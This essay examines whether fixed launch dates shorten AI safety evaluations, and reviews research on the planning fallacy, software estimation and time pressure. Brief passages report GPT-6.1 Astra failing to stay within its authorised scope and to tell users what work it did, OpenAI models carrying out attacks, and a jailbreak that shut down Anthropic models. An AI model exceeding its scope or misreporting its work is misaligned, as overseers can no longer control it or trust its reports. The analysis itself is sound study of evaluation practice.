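| Case | Date fixed first? | Testing cut or unfinished? | Request for more time? | Released on the date? |
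|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Yes, by OpenAI's leaders | Compressed into a week, but complete according to OpenAI | Employees complained | Yes |
| o3, April 2025 | Unclear | Less thorough, according to the newspaper's sources | Testers objected to the haste | In the expected week |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Unclear | No evidence | Yes, to improve the model | Launched despite the request |
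| Newest models, 2026 | A planned date existed | Executives added no monitoring | For monitoring, not time | Unclear |

Only GPT-4o comes close to four yeses, and even there OpenAI maintains that its staff finished the tests.

### Anthropic, Google and xAI

There is less evidence about other developers, and it is less direct. Anthropic gave AISI short notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not necessarily because of a launch date. In November 2026, employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios they feared their leaders would put profits before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Axios had more than two dozen sources, but fears about what leaders might do don't show that they cut any test short.

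Google and xAI have each published a safety report after releasing the model it covered. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model's safety. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. Either company could still have finished its tests before release.

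OpenAI's prominence in these accounts doesn't prove that it rushes more than its rivals. It may have more employees willing to talk, or attract more reporters. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Times that poor security was in some sense a problem specific to OpenAI, but that other companies were not much better.

### Releases that companies delayed

Companies do sometimes postpone a release. In July 2025 Altman announced on X that OpenAI would delay an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) planned for the following week. He said the company needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model in early August.

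That delay was unusually easy to justify. OpenAI can add safeguards to ChatGPT after launch or switch it off, but it can't recall weights people have already downloaded. It also stood to earn little directly from a model it was giving away.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case because it was a commercial flagship. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, according to Mother Jones, and abandoned the plan at the end of September. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. The model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks, but Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within bounds.

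This case shows that a test result can stop a flagship launch, but several circumstances probably made stopping easier than usual. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so customers didn't lose a product. It had planned the launch for some time in October, which is easier to abandon than a specific day promised to customers. It was also under heavy public scrutiny and had just paused training of its most advanced models, so launching another one would have been awkward. The company released its GPT-6.2 models in November.

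Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a late model probably costs it less than it would cost a company that depends on selling access to its models. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and it supported his argument that companies can hold themselves back.

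Anthropic's delay of Mythos was longer. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic could wait because it was ahead, whereas a company already behind would have lost customers sooner.

Governments can also delay releases. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) describes the staggered release of GPT-5.6, but this case is not evidence of what OpenAI would have done on its own.

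### Rivals and the cost of waiting

A developer that spends another month on testing loses a month of sales, and some customers may choose a rival and stay there. If the tests prevent a disaster, most of the benefit goes to people who aren't the developer's customers. Every developer might therefore prefer that all of them test for longer, but none wants to be the only one doing it.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that American companies at the frontier are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks.

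A failed launch is expensive too, so companies have a commercial reason to test. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US officials cited a possible jailbreak and ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone in response, as Keegan also reported. If a few more weeks of testing had found the jailbreak, they would have cost less than a long shutdown. But a manager choosing a release date knows what a month's delay costs and can only guess at the cost of an undiscovered problem.

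OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause concerns safeguards and doesn't mention testing time, but lower requirements usually take less time to meet.

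Such a clause has a reasonable justification, because withholding a dangerous ability from one company's customers protects few people if the ability is already available elsewhere. But two companies with similar clauses could each treat the other's release as grounds for lowering its own requirements. The public announcement OpenAI has promised would at least let outsiders see this happening.

Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company can therefore continue development in a close race, when pressure on the testing schedule is likely to be greatest. Anthropic could answer that pausing alone would hand the lead to a less careful developer. That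 is a serious argument, but the pledge now depends on what rivals do as well as on how dangerous the model is.

Even an unconditional rule needs someone to enforce it. After the attacks by OpenAI's models in July 2026, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have entered a risk category for which the company's policy was supposed to require a temporary pause in development. OpenAI decides which category a model belongs in and would also have to carry out the pause.

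### Promises of slower releases

By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that safety might slow their releases. Anthropic told Axios in November that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but also that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. Staff can misuse an unreleased model, and the model can misbehave on the company's own computers.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

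Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The share sale raised a record $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The timing may be a coincidence, but postponing a launch then would have been expensive.

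The sceptics' own evidence partly supports Anthropic. On 26 October, before the share sale, the company told investors in its prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that some part of the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But starting training later doesn't by itself give evaluators more time between training and release. If Anthropic started training six weeks late and kept the release date, evaluators could even have less.

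OpenAI has asked for rules that would also bind its rivals. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree to limit how capable their models may become until researchers can monitor them better, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The Greek site InfoCom reports that OpenAI said it had paused its own training and evaluation without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Common rules would remove that disadvantage, but waiting for them would also let a company avoid slowing down until its rivals agreed to do the same.

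### What these accounts can establish about cause

The anonymous accounts of GPT-4o's testing are more believable because an OpenAI representative confirmed that testers had only a week for the main risk tests and that the timing was tight. The launch date was already set when the team planned those tests, so it's reasonable to conclude that the date shortened them. For o3, outsiders have only the testers' word that competition was the reason for the short testing time.

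We can't work out how often commercial dates cut into evaluation time by counting these cases, because they leave out hundreds of ordinary decisions. People are more likely to call a reporter about a rushed test than about one that went to plan, and companies are more likely to publicise a delay that makes them look careful.

Showing that lost time led to a worse decision is even harder, because it requires knowing what the missing tests would have found. On launch day, a rushed evaluation can look the same whether the model is safe or dangerous. The employees who complained about GPT-4o thought the model would pass.

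Outsiders working inside the companies could in principle collect better evidence, but critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say OpenAI's new embedded assessors have narrow access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

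If an evaluator asked for another week and a manager refused, the exchange would probably be in those messages. A dated test plan would help even without them. If OpenAI published its test plan for GPT-4o as it stood before its leaders chose a date in May, along with a list of the tests staff had completed by the launch, outsiders could see which planned tests the deadline had cut.

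## How accurate are the estimates that teams make themselves?

If OpenAI had let GPT-4o's testers set the launch date, the schedule would have been only as accurate as their estimate of how long they needed. Psychologists and software researchers have spent decades comparing such estimates with how long the work actually took. People usually finish later than they expected, even when they know they tend to finish late.

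### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this habit the planning fallacy. It means confidently expecting your own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. The term doesn't cover misjudging a new kind of task, because there is no past record to ignore. Researchers have since found that people underestimate how long a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks will take, according to *Backward planning*, a later study of how people predict completion times.

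The famous underestimates are of building projects such as the Sydney Opera House, which planners in 1957 expected to open in 1963 for $7 million. A smaller version opened in 1973 for $102 million. But the backers of public works may quote low figures on purpose to win approval, and students writing a thesis have less reason to do that. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses and asked each for three forecasts of when they would finish. The course coordinator then recorded when the theses came in.

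| What the students forecast | Average forecast | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| The date if everything went as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Their most accurate prediction | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| The date if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 64% longer than their best estimates. That average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. More than half the students missed even their worst-case date, although the average gap between worst-case forecasts and actual times was small enough that it could be due to chance.

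Students who predicted they would take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times (the maximum is 1). They had a good idea of how much work they had left compared with other students, but most overestimated how fast they would do it.

Students working alone may not resemble a team of professionals. But Buehler and colleagues also cite a 1970 study of engineers who predicted, as a group, when overhauls of power-station equipment would be finished. The engineers, too, consistently underestimated how long the work would take.

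### Why people underestimate

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished between information about the task being forecast, such as the chapters still to write, and information about how long similar tasks took. They suggested that people concentrate on the task itself and imagine its steps in order, and those imagined steps seldom include a broken computer or a week of flu.

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. In the audible recordings, about 71% of the students' thoughts were plans, 7% were about past experience, and 3% were about problems that might come up. That fits the theory that people misjudge how long work will take because they ignore past experience. But the students who mentioned the past were not significantly more likely to finish on time, so the recordings alone don't show that ignoring it caused the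 error. A later experiment is better evidence, because the researchers told some students to connect their past experience with their forecast, and for those students the bias disappeared.

Remembering a late project doesn't help people estimate the next one if they have an excuse for the delay. When students explained why earlier work had run late, they tended to blame outside events that were unlikely to happen again. Someone who missed a deadline because relatives came to stay, for example, can still expect to meet the next one if no visit is planned.

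In another study, Buehler and colleagues tested whether students made optimistic forecasts only to look diligent. They told some students that the researchers would compare their forecasts with the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the ones who hadn't been told.

The psychologists Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argued in 2005 that people do consult their memories of past tasks, but remember the tasks as having taken less time than they did. A reminder to look back might be enough for people who ignore past tasks, but people who misremember how long tasks took need written records.

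*From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reviews psychologists' work on task duration together with engineers' work on the same problem, which engineers call expert-based effort estimation. A company's project can overrun for reasons that have nothing to do with psychology. The customer may have asked for more halfway through, or the "estimate" may have been a low bid to win the contract.

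People often overestimate how long very short tasks will take, so the planning fallacy mainly affects work that takes days or months. This includes most of the evaluation work described earlier.

### How far software projects overrun

In *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen found that software companies most often estimated projects by relying on the judgement of their own staff, and found no substantial evidence in favour of using formal models instead.

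In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen report that 60–80% of software projects take more effort or time than planned. The average overrun in the surveys they reviewed was 30–40%. An evaluation planned for three weeks would take four if it overran by a third.

A much larger figure is better known. In 1994 the Standish Group, a consultancy, reported in its CHAOS report that the average cost overrun was 189%, which would mean that a typical project cost almost three times its estimate. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, compared this with three surveys from 1984 to 1992, which had found average overruns of 33% or 34%. They couldn't find any reason why projects should have become so much worse by 1994, but they found several reasons to doubt the number:

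- Standish described it in incompatible ways. In one place the projects overran by 189%, and in another they cost 189% of the estimate, which is an overrun of 89%. When Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's own breakdown, they got close to 89%.
- The figure covered only "challenged" projects, and possibly cancelled ones. Many people who quoted it applied it to all projects.
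- Standish wrote that it had asked a random sample of IT executives to share "failure stories". A survey that asks for failures will find a lot of them.
- Standish may have counted projects that came in under budget as having an overrun of zero, which would raise the average.

When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked Standish how it had chosen the projects, it replied that telling them would be like giving away its business for free, so they couldn't prove that the figure was wrong. They admitted that they had used the figure uncritically in their own earlier research.

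Standish's figure fell to 142% for 1996 and 69% for 1998. According to InfoQ, Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, was concerned enough about the 1996 results to leave them unpublished while his staff investigated, and he attributed the change to real shifts in the software industry. Jørgensen and Moløkken thought such a fast improvement was a reason to doubt the method. By 2008, average overruns were 54% for cost and 79% for time, according to the Standish Group's *CHAOS Summary 2009* (2009).

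*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) applied Standish's definitions of project success to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the results didn't reflect what had happened in those projects. It also argued that the definitions encourage bad estimation. If a project counts as a success whenever it stays under its first estimate, a manager can succeed every time by making that estimate too high.

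The exaggerated industry average did practical harm. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate, and a report that excused the overrun by citing a worse industry average.

Even the more careful surveys can't show how accurately teams estimate when left alone. They compare the result with whatever figure the company recorded, which may have been a bid, a manager's target or the team's honest forecast. Moløkken-Østvold (2004) found in his doctoral thesis that projects for public clients were likely to overrun by more than comparable private ones. This difference could come from how clients buy software as easily as from how developers estimate the work.

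### Overconfident ranges

Estimates given as ranges are often too narrow. In studies by Jørgensen and his colleagues, ranges that software professionals called 90% certain contained the actual effort only about 60–70% of the time.

The students were overconfident too. In Buehler and colleagues' second study, they were 74% certain on average of finishing their academic projects by the date they gave, but finished 37% of them by then. In the think-aloud study, they were 84% certain, and 44% finished on time. Students who were more certain did somewhat better in the second study, but certainty was not significantly related to finishing on time in the think-aloud study.

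Overconfident estimates are a problem for a company that promises only dates its evaluators are 90% sure of meeting. If the evaluators' ranges were as overconfident as those of software professionals, and most of the misses were late, the company would miss about three dates in ten instead of one. A range that justified 90% confidence would have to be much wider, and evaluators may hesitate to give one because a manager who hears "between two and nine weeks" may conclude that the team doesn't know its job.

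### A number in the question

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, even if it is uninformative. Psychologists call this anchoring. In 2005 Jorge Aranda and Steve Easterbrook tested it on software estimates by giving people the same project description with different starting guesses. Those who saw a high guess gave higher estimates than those who saw a low one. Magne Jørgensen and Dag Sjøberg had found a similar effect from a customer's expectations, and the professionals in their experiment didn't seem to notice how much the customer's number had influenced them.

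A number in the question can also influence the estimate. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked some software professionals how much effort a piece of work required, and asked others how much they could complete in a given number of hours. The second group gave much lower estimates for the same work. Two further studies suggested that this was a form of anchoring.

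When a company has already fixed its release date, an evaluator is asked "What can you test by Friday?" instead of "How long would it take to test this model for biological risks?" Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik's result suggests that the evaluator, who already has only a week, will also plan more testing than fits in it.

Estimators find it hard to correct for the influence of a number they have already seen. In two studies that Jørgensen reports in *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*, software professionals seemed unable to describe how they got from understanding a problem to estimating the effort it would take. If they can't explain how they reached an estimate, they can't remove the influence of a number their manager gave them.

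Two studies by Buehler and colleagues suggest that a known deadline may shape a forecast. In the second study, students predicted when they would finish and only later reported their deadlines. Their predictions were weakly correlated with the deadlines (0.23). In the think-aloud study, students stated the deadline first, and the correlation was much stronger (0.87), although they rarely mentioned the deadline while thinking aloud. But the two studies also differed in other ways, and a longer piece of coursework naturally has both a later deadline and a later finish.

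The students who stated their deadlines first were also more accurate. They expected to take 6.0 days and took 7.1, whereas the students in the second study expected to take 5.8 days on academic work and took 10.7. This is a reason to tell a team the target date, because people tend to finish close to their deadlines and forecasts that account for this will be better. But a student can meet a deadline by handing in a weaker essay, and an evaluation team can meet one by dropping tests. The team's forecast of the date would then be correct even though it had not done all the work it had estimated.

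So a company can't get an independent estimate just by asking its evaluators after it has announced a launch. Once OpenAI's leaders had set the date for GPT-4o, that date might have influenced any estimate the testers gave, even if they were all trying to be honest. A company can guard against this by asking before anyone names a date, but that is difficult when everyone there knows a rival is about to launch.

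### Do estimates improve as the work goes on?

A common response is that early estimates are bound to be poor and will improve. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, drew this idea as a funnel in 1981. At the start of a project, before the team has decided exactly what to build, the actual effort might be four times the estimate or a quarter of it. The range narrows as the team makes decisions and closes when the work is finished. The writer Steve McConnell later popularised the name "cone of uncertainty".

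Todd Little checked the cone of uncertainty in 2006 against project records from Landmark Graphics, which made software for the oil industry. He found a long tail of projects that took much longer than estimated. The range of error, as a proportion of the time remaining, stayed nearly the same throughout a project.

An example helps reconcile the two pictures. Suppose work often takes up to twice as long as the team forecasts. When the team forecasts ten more weeks, it might need 20, and when it later forecasts one more week, it might need two. The possible delay has shrunk from ten weeks to one, as the cone suggests, but only because less work remains. The team hasn't become any better at estimating how long the remaining work will take.

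McConnell defends the cone of uncertainty as the best a team can achieve, and says the range narrows only if the team settles the open questions. Little's records show that improvement isn't automatic, though they come from a single company and can't rule out that some teams improve. This matters most for work at the end of a schedule. An evaluator with one week left before a launch may still need two, and by then the company has usually told its customers the date.

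### METR's trial of AI tools

A team's past experience is less useful if its tools have changed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR that shows how badly people can judge the effect of a new tool. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI.

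The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19% longer. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Developers were free to stop using the AI tools if they noticed that the tools were slowing them down, so Becker and colleagues think that overoptimism about the tools probably contributed to the slowdown. The developers also knew their code very well, which left less for the AI to add, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

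The misjudgement harms planning more than the slowdown does. Suppose a job takes ten days without AI. A team that expected a 24% saving would plan for 7.6 days, but with a 19% slowdown the job would take 11.9, an overrun of 57%. The developers in the same trial misjudged how AI would affect their speed, but they were reasonable judges of their own familiar work and could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

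The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, and reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both results are consistent with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they might have had to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it harder to keep people who relied on AI.

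The developers in the second experiment may have had some idea which tasks AI would speed up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, compared with 6% overall.

People's own reports are still much higher than anything METR has measured in a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, they gave a median answer of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. These workers used newer tools than the developers in the first trial, and they may really have been much faster. But METR examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions.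 It could find public work by only two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Forecasters can also underestimate AI. In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's figure is uncertain, with a likely range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and it measures a whole company's progress rather than the time one person needs for a task. Still, adding a fixed margin to every estimate wouldn't correct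 errors that go in both directions.

### When a team's estimate is good

Experience alone doesn't make people good at estimating. The power-station engineers knew their equipment, and the students had been handing in coursework for years. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their previous projects later than expected, yet they didn't use that record when making new estimates.

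An estimate is more likely to be right if the team has done nearly the same job several times with the same tools, and has written down both its forecasts and the results. Written records are more reliable than memory, and they make it harder to dismiss every late finish as an exception. Frequent results also help, because a team that learns only once a year how wrong it was has little evidence to learn from. Moløkken-Østvold found that flexible methods that deliver software in small steps may reduce overruns, and frequent results may be one reason, although a flexible team can also stay within its budget by leaving out some of the planned work.

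Teams can estimate how long an evaluation will take more accurately when they have run it before. A team that has run the same automated tests on ten earlier checkpoints can look up how long each run took and how long people spent reading the results. It can then give a good estimate for the eleventh, unless the new model behaves in a way that makes people reread the transcripts. If the same team has to design a test for an ability that no earlier model had, it has no such record, so its estimate will be closer to a guess.

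## What does a fixed deadline do to the quality of the work?

Teams usually need more time than they estimate, so a manager may see little point in letting them choose the date. Many managers also believe that work expands to fill the time available (Parkinson's law). If they are right, an evaluation team given six weeks will spend all six on a job it could have done in four.

### The case for deadlines

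The historian C. Northcote Parkinson published his law in *The Economist* in 1955 as a joke about civil servants. He pointed out that between 1914 and 1928 the number of large warships the Royal Navy had in commission fell from 62 to 20, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. Those figures show an office growing while its work shrank, but they don't show that people take longer over a task when they have more time.

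In 1966 the psychologists Aronson and Gerard gave some people five minutes to prepare a short talk and others 15, then let everyone take as long as they liked to prepare a second. The people who had started with 15 minutes spent longer on the second talk. A year later, Bryan and Locke found that people with generous time limits worked more slowly, apparently because they set themselves easier goals.

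Deadlines also help people who put work off. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch paid students to find mistakes in three texts over three weeks, and docked their pay for lateness. Some students had to hand in one text a week, some chose their own deadlines, and the rest only had to finish everything by the end. The students with weekly deadlines found the most mistakes, and those with a single final deadline found the fewest.

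That result supports interim deadlines, such as a date for each round of tests. It also counts against letting a team set all its own deadlines, since the students who chose their own did worse than those with weekly deadlines. It doesn't support a shorter evaluation, because all the students had the same three weeks.

The consultants Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister think that managers take Parkinson's law much too seriously. In *Parkinson’s Law Revisited*, a chapter of their book *Peopleware*, they describe managers who are convinced that the only way to get work done is to set an impossibly optimistic delivery date. Against this they cite Jeffery and Lawrence (1985), in *Managing programming productivity*, who compared the productivity of software projects according to who had estimated the effort. *Peopleware* gives these averages, where a higher number means more output for the same effort:

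| Who made the estimate | Projects | Average productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 23 | 6.6 |
| Programmer and supervisor | 16 | 7.8 |
| Programmer alone | 19 | 8.0 |
| Systems analyst | 21 | 9.5 |
| Nobody | 24 | 12.0 |

Compared with programmers whose supervisors estimated their work, those who made their own estimates were 21% more productive, and those with no estimate were 82% more productive. DeMarco and Lister conclude that bad estimates discourage people, and that the worst estimate is a date nobody believes in.

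The comparison doesn't prove that teams should set their own dates, although it is often quoted as proof. The projects were not assigned to the five groups at random, so the type of project could explain the whole pattern. A company may not bother to estimate a small, easy job, and may send a supervisor to estimate one that is already in trouble. The figures also measure output rather than quality, and an estimate isn't the same as a deadline. They are still some evidence against the claim that programmers slow down whenever nobody holds them to a date, because the 24 projects without an estimate did not do badly.

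### Admitting a delay or hiding it

In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), Robert Austin of Harvard Business School uses a mathematical model to work out what developers might do when they can't finish in time. He assumes that they care about quality but also fear that missing a deadline would hurt their careers. According to a summary by Asad Ladha, the article begins with a small team that discovers a new requirement late in a project and takes shortcuts to meet its deadline.

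The model works in four steps:

1. A manager gives each developer a deadline for a task.
2. Each developer finds out whether careful work will fit into the time. If it will, they do careful work and finish on time.
3. If it won't, they can ask for more time, which makes them look bad, or take a shortcut, which lets them deliver on time with a flaw the manager can't see.
4. The shortcut may cause trouble later, so it also has an expected cost to the developer.

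Each developer's choice depends on what the others are likely to do. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, describes the model as a prisoner's dilemma between two developers. In such a game, each player does what seems best individually, and both can end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Some invented numbers show how this can work in a simplified version. Suppose that admitting a delay costs a developer 10 points if the other developer delivers on time, but only 2 if both admit to being late, because then neither stands out. A shortcut has an expected cost of 4 points. If the other developer is honest about delays, the choice depends on how often deadlines are too short:

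| Chance that a deadline is too short | Expected cost of admitting a delay | What a late developer does | Tasks with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | Takes a shortcut | 10% |
| 50% | 6.0 | Takes a shortcut | 50% |
| 70% | 4.4 | Takes a shortcut | 70% |
| 90% | 2.8 | Admits the delay | None |

Austin finds that shortcuts become more common as deadlines get tighter, but can disappear altogether once more than 75% of deadlines are too short, because nearly everybody is then late and being late is no longer embarrassing. This is why he finds that adding slack doesn't always preserve quality. If a manager relaxed the deadlines from the last row of the table to the second, a team that took no shortcuts would start taking them on half its tasks.

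But honesty isn't guaranteed even in the last row. If one developer expects the other to hide delays, admitting a delay means losing 10 points no matter how tight the deadlines are, so both will take shortcuts. Two teams with identical deadlines could therefore behave quite differently, depending on what the developers in each team believe about each other.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reports that Austin recommends aggressive deadlines on the condition that missing them is acceptable, and that he says managers should keep deadlines separate from the estimates they use for planning. The title of the publisher's press release, INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), omits this condition. StickyMinds' *Will Tighter Deadlines Improve Software Quality* likewise reports that Austin thinks developers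 need tighter deadlines rather than looser ones.

A public launch date doesn't meet Austin's condition. Once a company has announced that a model will be out on 1 December, an evaluator who asks for another week is asking the company to break a promise to customers, and can't count on everybody else being late too. This case is close to the middle rows of the table, where the date is tight and missing it has serious consequences. An internal target that managers fully expect to miss would be closer to meeting the condition.

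Evaluators can also hide a shortcut more easily than people in most other jobs. A programmer who skips a step may leave a bug that crashes the program a month later, but an evaluator who skimps on elicitation gets a low score, which looks like evidence that the model is safe.

Austin's result is mathematical, and *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, which describes two laboratory experiments on it, notes that the model had spread widely before anyone tested it. An experiment in a review by Kuutila and colleagues gives some support to one of the model's assumptions. People under time pressure were more willing to report bad news about a project and more likely to feel that it was their responsibility to do so. This gives reason to doubt that pressure always leads to concealment, though participants in an experiment don't risk a promotion by reporting bad news.

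### Time pressure in software projects

In a careful 2009 study of real projects, Ning Nan and Donald Harter measured schedule pressure as the gap between the team's estimate and the time negotiated with the customer, divided by the estimate. If a team thinks it needs 20 weeks and the customer agrees to 15, the pressure is 25%. This gap is almost exactly the difference between a schedule based on an estimate and one based on a fixed date.

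Nan and Harter expected a U-shaped curve, in which a little pressure shortens a project and a lot lengthens it. In data from an international technology company with annual revenue of $25 billion, they found this curve for budget pressure but no significant curve for schedule pressure. They suggested that customers' involvement in the projects might have cancelled out any benefit. Lohan, Acton and Conboy (2014) nevertheless cite the article in support of the "widely accepted" idea that groups perform better under time pressure up to a point and then get worse. The article also can't show how a shorter schedule affects quality, because Nan and Harter studied time and effort and held quality constant.

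Kuutila and colleagues searched 5,414 sources and kept 102 papers on time pressure in software engineering. Most of the high-quality studies reported that people under time pressure got more done but the quality of their work was lower.

This seems to contradict most of the models that companies use to predict costs, which assume that squeezing a schedule increases the total hours a project needs. Both can be true if hurried work has to be redone. In interviews for one of the models in the review, developers said that they worked harder under pressure but began to skip code reviews, tests and documentation. The work then goes faster at first, but the missing tests add work later, when customers find the bugs.

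Testing seems to suffer more than other work. The review contains more papers on quality assurance, which includes testing and fixing defects, than on any other stage of development. Kuutila and colleagues suggest this is because quality assurance comes last, just before the most critical deadline. One study also found that testers and developers talked to each other less under pressure, which would make puzzling results slower to resolve.

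Another study in the review found that the delivery date had affected the development process in 93% of the failed projects it examined. The figure is only for failures, and delivery dates may affect most successful projects as well.

Pressure can also change who gets listened to. Leslie Perlow and her colleagues followed an internet start-up for 19 months, as it grew from four students into a company worth $125 million and then went bankrupt. Fast decisions helped it at first. Its managers then created a sense of emergency to keep the pace up, and eventually decision-makers ignored valid objections because deciding quickly had become more important than deciding well. One company can't show how common this is, but a safety team's objection the week before a launch would be easy to ignore.

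### Two experiments on testing

The results of controlled experiments are more favorable to deadlines. In 2014, Mika Mäntylä and three colleagues reported an experiment in which participants wrote test cases for software and reviewed a list of requirements for mistakes, two tasks that resemble parts of an evaluation. The experiment used a crossover design, in which each person does one task under time pressure and the other without it, so that differences in skill don't distort the comparison. It had 54 participants and produced 97 observations.

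Mäntylä and his colleagues found that time pressure made people more efficient at writing test cases, by 1.28 standard deviations (a large effect), and at reviewing requirements, by 0.65 (a medium effect). They found no significant drop in how well people did the work and no significant increase in their frustration.

The lack of a significant drop in quality doesn't show that there was none. If the 97 observations were spread evenly, each job had about 24 with pressure and 24 without. Samples of that size give a good chance of detecting a drop only if it is large, roughly 0.8 standard deviations, so a smaller one could easily have gone unnoticed.

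A year earlier, Mäntylä and Juha Itkonen had published an experiment in which 130 students looked for defects in software by hand. Some had a fixed two-hour slot and others could take as long as they needed. Five students with two hours each, or ten hours total, found 71% more defects than one student who spent 9.9 hours. This is good evidence that a company can make up for a short window by adding testers, at least when they can work at the same time. Extra testers wouldn't help with work that has to happen in order, such as fixing a weakness and then testing the fix.

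We can't learn much from either experiment about searching for unknown failures. The researchers could check how well people had done because someone knew what a good set of test cases looked like, or which defects the software contained. Nobody has a comparable list of failures for a new AI model, so an evaluator who misses a dangerous ability under time pressure appears to have worked faster.

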